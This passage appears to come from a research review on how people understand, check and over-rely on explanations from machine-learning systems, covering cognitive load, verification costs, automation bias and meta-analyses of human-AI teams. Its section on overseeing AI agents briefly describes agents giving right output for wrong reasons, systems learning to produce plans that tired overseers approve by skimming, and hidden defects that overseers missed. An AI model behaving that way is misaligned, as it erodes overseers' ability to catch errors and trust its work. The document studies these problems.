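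*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier report on the research, found that participants responded faster when the rules spelled out the conditions than when they used shorter names for them, by about 15 seconds in one setting and 12 in the other. Participants also rated the spelled-out versions slightly better. Each additional concept added about 8 seconds to the response time in the first setting and 5 in the second.

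This can be consistent with the benefits of chunking, because a name only saves effort once the reader knows what it stands for. Each question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to learn a concept and reuse it. An officer who saw "thin file" every day would probably come to read it as one item, and then the short version might be faster.

In the 2018 report, harder explanations affected how long people took much more than how accurate they were. People apparently compensated by reading for longer. An officer with a queue of applications may not have time to do that, so an explanation that only slowed people down in an experiment could cause mistakes at work.

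### COGAM: simplifying an explanation to a set load

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), tried to estimate the mental load of an explanation in advance, so that a program could reduce it. They started from generalized additive models, which add up one contribution per feature, as the loan score does. Each contribution can follow a curve, so an extra month in the job might help an applicant a lot in the first year and hardly at all after the fifth. The explanation is a grid of graphs, one for each feature.

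A sparse linear model is much simpler. It uses fewer features and gives each a single weight, which fits on one bar, but it is usually less accurate. COGAM produces a mixture of curves and bars in four steps:

1. **Count the visual chunks.** A curve has one more chunk than it has peaks and troughs, because readers tend to break a line where it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three.
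2. **Calibrate the count to reading time.** The researchers had 305 people study explanations with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars.
3. **Simplify the curves.** The program removes the features that say least about the outcome, straightens those that are already close to a line, and smooths the rest.
4. **Choose a version.** Each combination has an accuracy and an estimated load, and the designer picks the best compromise.

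For the smoothing, the program minimises:

squared prediction errors + λ × total bending of the curves

A larger λ gives smoother curves that fit the data less closely.

The calibration gave roughly this formula for load:

load = chunks in curves + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 1.26 × bars

Suppose a loan explanation has three curves with three chunks each, for a load of 9. If the program keeps one curve and turns the other two into bars, which count as 1.26 each, the load falls to 3 + 2 × 1.26, or about 5.5. Load corresponds to the logarithm of reading time, so doubling the load does not mean doubling the reading time.

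The evidence that each bend adds to the load is weak. In the original regression, people took longer to read explanations with more curves, but for a given number of curves, more chunks were associated with slightly shorter reading times. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied in the study, so the two effects are hard to separate. The model also explained only about a third of the variation in log reading time, even with people's age and recall included.

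The main experiment used explanations of house prices. Of 1,858 people who started, 398 passed a graph-reading test. Each of them saw the full set of curves, the bars alone or a COGAM mixture. They studied the explanation for as long as they liked, knowing it would disappear, and then reproduced parts of it from memory. Later they saw it again and answered questions about how much the price would change if one factor changed.

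People read the mixture about as quickly as the bars and remembered it about as well. They took longer to read the full curves and remembered them less accurately. Self-rated effort did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed these differences. Ratings averaged 5.77 on a seven-point scale, and Abdul and colleagues suggest that everyone found the task demanding and had no other version to compare it with.

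The researchers conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. The memory results fit this conclusion, but the answers to questions about price changes show the opposite pattern. People answered these questions most accurately with the full curves, less accurately with the mixture and least accurately with the bars. A loan officer normally has the explanation in front of him, so this result may matter more to him than how well he could redraw the explanation from memory.

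The experiment's design also favoured COGAM, because the researchers chose a mixture that was about as accurate as the full curves and had about the same estimated load as the bars. In simulations on four datasets, such a mixture was not always available. Only about a fifth of the people who tried the graph test went on to the experiment, so many ordinary users would probably struggle with all three explanations.

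### Why one format suits one task

Cognitive fit theory may explain why the curves were harder to remember but better for answering questions. Iris Vessey proposed it in 1991 to explain why people did better with graphs than with tables in some experiments and worse in others. People do well when the format presents information in the form the task requires. Otherwise, they have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

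A reader can find out how much a price changes between two values of a feature by comparing the heights of two points on a curve. With a bar, she has to multiply the feature's weight by the change in its value. One participant complained that the multipliers left them "doing a large portion of the math". But bars make it easier to find the feature with the largest weight, because the reader can immediately see which bar is longest, while with curves she has to compare several graphs.

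The loan officer has several tasks, so no single format is likely to be best for all of them. A bar chart may be enough for him to tell an applicant which factor counted most against her. A counterfactual explanation is better for telling her how far she would have to reduce her debts, because it already contains the number. He needs her file to find out whether the debts in the system are real.

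The theory is easy to apply after the results are in, because a researcher can nearly always find some way in which the winning format fitted the task. It is more useful if the researcher predicts beforehand which format will win. Fit is also not the only factor, since people may accept a slightly less accurate method if it saves time, an assumption built into the CoXAM model.

### Medical students and chest X-rays

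Herm compared five kinds of explanation in one experiment. He recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Each student saw six chest X-rays, one without an explanation and one with each kind. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient had COVID-19, then rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average time |
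|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change would alter the decision | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model decided as it did | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |
| Why it did not decide otherwise | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |

Every kind of explanation reduced effort, and the "why" explanation, which outlined the relevant part of the image, did best on all three measures. Similar images took longer than counterfactuals but felt less demanding, so more time doesn't always mean more effort. Across the experiment, the correlation between time and effort was 0.45.

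Herm also found that students were right more often when they reported less effort, with a correlation of −0.86. That figure appears to come from only seven averages, one for each point on the effort scale, so it exaggerates how well effort predicts whether a particular student will be right. The different explanations could also have produced the pattern even if effort had no effect on accuracy. If the outlined area made the diagnosis obvious, it would have both reduced the students' effort and helped them be right more often.

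Herm ranked the explanations by "mental efficiency", a measure that rises with accuracy and falls with effort and time. The "why" explanation scored highest (0.34) and no explanation scored lowest (−0.34). But students can also score very high on this measure by copying an accurate AI. The AI in this study had classified about 96% of its validation images correctly, so a student who guessed its answer from the outline and agreed without looking at the lungs would usually have been right, quickly and with little effort.

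Herm's results are good evidence that some explanations feel much easier than others. They don't show that the easiest ones help people check a decision, because the experiment did not test whether students could catch wrong advice. Herm warns that the simplest explanations may have encouraged overreliance and calls for research on whether people notice the AI's errors.

### When seeing the model hides its mistakes

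*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people noticed a model's errors. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Some could see its weights and calculation, while others saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same details of each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

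The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The test had ten ordinary apartments followed by two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's prices were much too high. People who saw the two-feature model's calculation were best at predicting its output. They followed it no more closely on the ordinary apartments than people with the eight-feature black box did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see a model's calculation corrected its mistakes on the two unusual apartments less than people who could not.

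The researchers suspected information overload. An officer busy adding up contributions might similarly miss that the file gives a shop assistant's monthly income as 40,000 dollars instead of 4,000. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its calculation corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared.

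The results fit less well with another possible explanation, that people trusted a model more when they could see how it worked. People didn't follow the clear two-feature model more closely on ordinary apartments, and the effect of the note suggests that they had overlooked something rather than decided to defer to the model.

Still, none of this measures load directly. People may have had enough working memory to spot the extra bathroom but spent their time looking at the weights instead. In a later, unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. This result is consistent with overload, but testing that explanation requires a separate measure of load.

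### Time and workload in clinics

Professionals have less time to spare than paid participants in an online experiment. In interviews for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists cared as much about efficiency as about diagnostic accuracy, and one admitted that "often you consciously compromise". Two said they would need more time for each image without the AI's colour labels to give them a quick overview. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and accuracy in diagnosis and treatment.

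How much time an explanation takes may depend on the user's experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which features mattered most, with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Overall, AICare did not significantly change how long tasks took. Clinicians with five years' experience or less took about 32% less time with it, but the researchers treat this only as a potential trend.

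Such a difference would fit the expertise reversal effect, a finding from cognitive load theory that guidance that helps beginners can burden experts. A junior doctor might use the display to decide where to look first, while a senior one already knows where to look and has to compare the display with her own judgement. But task time alone can't show whether the junior clinicians found the work easier or checked less.

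A study of 87 optometrists shows why measuring workload alone is not enough. The optometrists decided how urgently patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needed to see a specialist. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports that AI support raised their accuracy from 50.8% to 59.9% without increasing workload. The published version, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the explanations themselves did not improve accuracy. Explanations produced by a separate method after training also made the optometrists follow more of the AI's wrong recommendations.

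## When do people check an AI decision, and when do they skip the check?

A loan officer who can check a decision may still think it isn't worth his time. Going through an applicant's file takes a few minutes, and he will usually find that the system was right.

### What a check is worth

A check pays when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss the person avoids by finding it, and *c* is the time, effort or money the check takes.

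In an example with invented numbers, the system is wrong about 5% of applications, checking the file finds 60% of the errors, and each missed error gives the officer 40 minutes of extra work later. A check then spares him an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes of later work, so it saves time overall if it takes one minute but not if it takes three. A three-minute check would save time only if the system were wrong more than 12.5% of the time.

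An explanation can make a check more likely to succeed, or quicker if the officer only has to read one page instead of the whole file. But a reason that merely sounds convincing may lower his estimate of *p*, and he may then skip a check that would have been worth making.

The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose checking also leads the officer to override 2% of the system's right decisions, and each of these mistakes also wastes 40 minutes. The benefit then falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.76 minutes to 0.44 minutes, so even the one-minute check now takes more time than it saves.

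It also matters who bears the loss *L*. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses the loan, but the officer may lose nothing, because the bank never finds out that she would have repaid. So skipping the check can make sense for the officer even when it harms the applicant.

### Testing the account with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh effort against benefits in this way, though not necessarily consciously. They suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task alone.

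In five studies with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. They got suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

The first study varied the size of the maze. People who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more in medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 × 10). The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance in the easy mazes, which people could solve quickly by themselves, but reduced it in the hard ones (50 × 50). The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one, and they suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance how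 hard a maze must be for the route to reduce overreliance.

The second study made the explanation harder to use. Some people read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right...") instead of seeing it on the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, and in an unplanned analysis they did no better than people with no explanation. A small third study made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three.

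In the fourth study, 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.

In the last study, 76 people chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one with an explanation. The smaller amount changed after each choice to get closer to the point where the person valued both options equally. People would give up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for written directions.

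These results mostly fit the cost-benefit account, but the main measure was whether people accepted wrong answers, which doesn't show whether they checked them. The blue line reduces the effort of checking, but it also makes a check more likely to succeed, since a person tracing an ordinary line can miss the wall. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better checks rather than more of them. The reward study is the best evidence that people choose whether to check, because the money didn't change the mazes or the explanations.

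### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it allows this. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

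Explanations differ in how much they help people check an AI's answer. Suppose an AI shows that 8,633 is not a prime number by factoring it into 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand could take two dozen divisions, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. Suppose instead that an AI predicts a patient will be back in hospital within a month because she is 81 and has had three admissions this year. Her doctor can confirm both facts and still not know whether she will return.

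An explanation's format doesn't determine whether people can use it to check an AI's answer. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted sentence from a trustworthy source can confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may later call the film terrible.

If people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the other cases alone, so the team's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This calculation leaves out the effort of checking, which would be considerable because nine out of ten checks would only show that the AI was wrong.

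To support their argument, they list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with AI explanations did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and people with explanations did better than either alone in all five. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

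The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published. Knowing that an explanation helped makes it easy to call it verifiable. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, yet their list gives each task a yes or a no.

An explanation can also expose an error, even if it can't prove an answer right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but think such cases are rare, because AI systems often give plausible reasons for wrong answers. AI systems can also give bad reasons for a correct diagnosis, which may lead the doctor to reject it.

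Requiring the team to do better than both the person and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, similar meals helped people correct more errors than lists of ingredients did, even though the similar meals did not prove the answer. Explanations that people can't fully verify may therefore still help them catch some errors. Fok and Weld's argument seems strongest at explaining why the team so rarely does better than the AI alone.

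Many decisions also involve chance. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications with the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to say a loan officer should have followed the advice for one and not the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what a person could expect at the time, and the formula uses the same standard for checks. An officer who skips a check on a very accurate system may have acted sensibly even if that decision turns out to be wrong.

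### Time pressure and other demands

Checking an AI decision is a greater burden when other work is waiting. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a puzzle based on the alien medicine task of Lage and colleagues. People used a set of rules to choose a medicine for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom that led to its recommendation, which people could easily verify.

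In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a countdown for the whole session and a timer showing the recommended 60 seconds per alien. In the table, the best medicine scores 1 and an acceptable one scores 0.5.

| | Timer | Seconds per alien | Average score | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| AI advice shown at once | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
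| AI advice shown at once | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| AI advice shown after the person's own answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| AI advice shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

When the advice appeared at once, the timer significantly increased overreliance, from 41% to 59%. Some of the flawed advice was harmless because it included medicines that worked but were not the best.

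Following the AI more may have been a reasonable way to cope with the timer. The timer lowered the average score by 0.15 for people without AI, but by only 0.03 for people who saw the AI's advice immediately. At the average speeds in the table, the second group would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the timer and 16 without it, for total scores of roughly 22 and 12. Whether treating more aliens is worth the lower average score depends on how much harm a wrong medicine does.

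In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timer was on for half of each person's session. Overreliance on advice shown at once rose from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, which was not significant. People who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it disappeared, which could have hidden the effect, so in the main experiment one group used the timer and another did not.

Other results are mixed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people worse at telling when to use AI advice. But Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less. Whether people see the advice before or after answering may explain the difference. Accepting the advice is quickest when it comes first, but people who have already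 answered can save time by keeping their answer.

Time pressure has also had unclear effects on medical experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold (25%). This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. These harmful changes made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, though the errors were larger under pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often experts gave in to wrong advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which also covers 560 assessments of this kind, reports that agreement with the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0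 to 1. Neither result comes with a significance test.

Higher stakes don't always improve decisions. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* threatened people with a loss of money. They spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their final decisions were less accurate. In the maze experiment, people did better when they could earn more. The two experiments used different tasks, and one offered a gain while the other threatened a loss, so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

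There is even less evidence on other demands. Giving people a second task would be the most direct way to use up their working memory, but experiments that do this while people receive AI advice seem to be very rare, if any exist. The method is also hard to use online. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), which did not involve AI advice, people had to remember a pattern of dots while solving probability problems, and this second task revealed no difference in load between the ways of presenting the problems.

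Correlations between reported effort and errors, like the one Herm found, can't fill this gap, because the explanation may have affected both. The same problem arises in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* by Cau and Spano (2025), in which 288 people each judged eight loan requests. When the AI was more confident, people followed it more and reported less cognitive load, but the lower load may not be why they followed it more.

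### Automation bias and rare errors

People may also accept a wrong decision without weighing anything up. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The loan officer makes an error of commission if he follows the system's advice to reject a good applicant, and an error of omission if he overlooks a forged payslip because the system did not flag it.

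This can be consistent with the cost-benefit account. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of clinical decision support that found automation bias depends partly on how much effort verifying the advice takes. A person may have learned over many cases that accepting the advice saves effort.

But people also follow advice when a check should be worthwhile. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's leading answers made them more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the others. They adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. With *p* at 62%, almost any check would be worthwhile, but perhaps people did not realise how unreliable the AI was on these questions.

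Very accurate systems create the opposite problem. If the bank's system is wrong in 0.5% of cases instead of 5%, a check saves the officer only about seven seconds on average, and few checks are that quick. He also gets little practice at spotting errors. Even if he checked 100 decisions and caught every error, he would have a 61% chance of finding none, and might conclude that the system is always right.

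People's attention may also fade even if they want to stay alert. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes Spatola's own research, in which people relied more on AI over time if it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

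Most of the experiments in this section can't show what happens when errors are rare, because the AI in them was often wrong. It was wrong in about a fifth of the mazes, and 40% of its advice about the aliens was wrong or second best. People who see an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert that the officer would not have, so overreliance could well be higher at work than in these experiments.

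### People who like thinking, and people who avoid explanations

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, those who enjoy mental effort should check more. Psychologists call this trait "need for cognition" and measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

There is only weak evidence that need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, affects whether people check AI decisions. In their loan study, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with low and high need for cognition. They suggest that the trait may matter less when a task is complex. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign in their hard mazes that the trait changed how much explanations reduced overreliance, but an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes suggested that explanations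 made less difference to people who scored higher. Swaroop and colleagues found a weak, statistically nonsignificant link between the trait and overreliance, although they cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues that found a significant one.

Still, some people seem to rely on AI more than others. In the alien experiments, the people who followed flawed advice most often in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half, but the personality questions did not predict who they would be.

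People may also avoid an explanation because they don't want to know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers and decided on real 10,000-dollar loans using an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations showed that the AI had penalised applicants for being female or not white. People who saw this were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation.

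When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when the applicants' demographics were hidden. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance that let people follow the profitable advice more comfortably, without knowing that it was discriminatory. People can therefore avoid an explanation because of what they would feel obliged to do after reading it, and a financial reward can make them less willing to read it.

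A second experiment found that participants also skipped explanations because they undervalued them, even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and led to more accurate decisions. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through the possible cases. Suppose the loan officer knows that an applicant has just left her job for a better one. If the system rejected her because she is new in her job, he should probably override it, but if it rejected her for her debts, he should not. He will see the value of the explanation only if he considers in advance what he would do in each case.

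### Overseeing AI agents

The checks described so far each concern a single decision, but an AI agent carries out many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents takes more attention than people can give and erodes the abilities they need to do it.

The overseer is usually also the user, who has to approve the agent's actions, judge whether each step is safe and keep track of its plan while trying to get a job done. The agent produces reasoning, plans and results faster than she can read them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that she may need to review how an agent works as well as its output, because agents can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and colleagues describe users with "approval fatigue",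 who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The formula shows how this can happen even to a sensible person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent takes 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of containing an error. Reading a step takes 30 seconds, finds 60% of errors and saves 40 minutes for each error found. The average saving per step is 0.01 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.24 minutes, or about 14 seconds, which is less than the time spent reading it. Yet about 40% of such runs contain at least one error. Checking only the final result would take less time, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this misses some errors and that some actions are irreversible.

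Many agents still work in short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the same study, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so human attention matters a great deal. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent should stop and ask. The amount of human review could fall substantially. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

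Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseers get worse over time. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve plans that are merely easy to skim, the systems may learn to produce more of them.

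The evidence for this decline is rather indirect. Bainbridge wrote long before AI agents existed. Some developers report that supervising agents is mentally dulling, but people who publish such complaints may not be typical. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They took shortcuts, but this doesn't show that their skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early EEG evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is not the same as checking an agent's work. Better evidence would come from following overseers for months and counting the errors they catch.

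Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. The paper also considers the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and replies that explanations need attention too and that no interface can fully make up for long sessions.

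Inattention may not be the whole problem, though. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents on coding tasks. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. Their checks had little chance of finding the error, so running the same tests more attentively would not have helped much.

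## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

The loan officer may decide better with the bank's system than without it, but that doesn't mean the reasons on his screen help him. He might do just as well if the screen showed only "reject". To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see both the advice and an explanation to people who see the same advice alone.

### Choosing the comparison

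Suppose a bank divides its loan officers at random into three groups, tests them on old loans whose outcomes it knows, and gets these invented results:

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| Officers with the system's advice | 78% |
| Officers with the advice and an explanation | 79% |
| The system alone | 80% |

Advice with explanations made the bank's officers nine points more accurate, but eight of those points came from the advice and only one from the explanation. The officers would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every AI decision.

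The bank should use the 70% comparison to decide whether to give its officers the system, the 80% comparison to decide whether to let them override it, and the 78% comparison to decide whether to show them explanations.

Real results can differ in the same way. In the glaucoma experiment, optometrists benefited from the AI's support but not from its explanations.

### What an effect size means

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The experiments may measure different things, for example correct diagnoses or errors in house price estimates, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale, such as the standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

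If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 5 points is an effect size of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The meta-analyses below use a version called Hedges' *g*, which corrects for a tendency to overestimate effects in small samples.

The same effect size can mean a larger gain in one job than in another. If all the officers performed almost equally well, with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect size of 0.5 would be a gain of only one point.

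### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23).

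Results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
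| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. This seems plausible, since someone who can recognise a bird can often tell when the AI has misidentified it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made little difference to how well people and AI performed together. Human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them, and the difference between these two figures was not significant. They conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

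This is weak evidence about explanations, though, because many of the conditions came from different experiments. For example, researchers might add explanations mainly to hard tasks, and the difficulty could hide a benefit.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which the second comparison requires.

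In the new analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This gain is measured against people working alone, so it need not contradict the earlier result. The systems that gave explanations may simply have given better advice in these experiments. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

The automated method also adds some uncertainty. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Most of the disagreements were over papers the agent could not open. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

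### Advice with and without an explanation

Haag made the more direct comparison. He combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which separate groups of people worked with and without explanations, and counted only whether their decisions were right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
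| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, these are gains of about 5 points and 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would do better than a randomly chosen person with no advice about 64% of the time, but better than one with plain advice only about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

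Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the results. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, which was not significantly different from zero.

The confidence interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so their results fit anything from slight harm to a small gain. They fit poorly with a large average improvement in decisions from explanations. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, also found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

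No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily produce differences this large. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests, in line with cognitive fit theory, that an explanation's type matters less than whether it suits the task.

His analysis also leaves out some possible benefits. He excluded studies that showed people explanations only after each decision, to help them with the next one, and he did not measure time, effort or fairness. An officer who learns from explanations over several months could gain more than a participant who sees them for half an hour.

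### When people learn the right answers

Participants may also get little from explanations because they never find out which ones accompanied mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. A typical study had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten papers gave outcome feedback in any condition.

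The table compares the performance of people using AI with that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Under the researchers' statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
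| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
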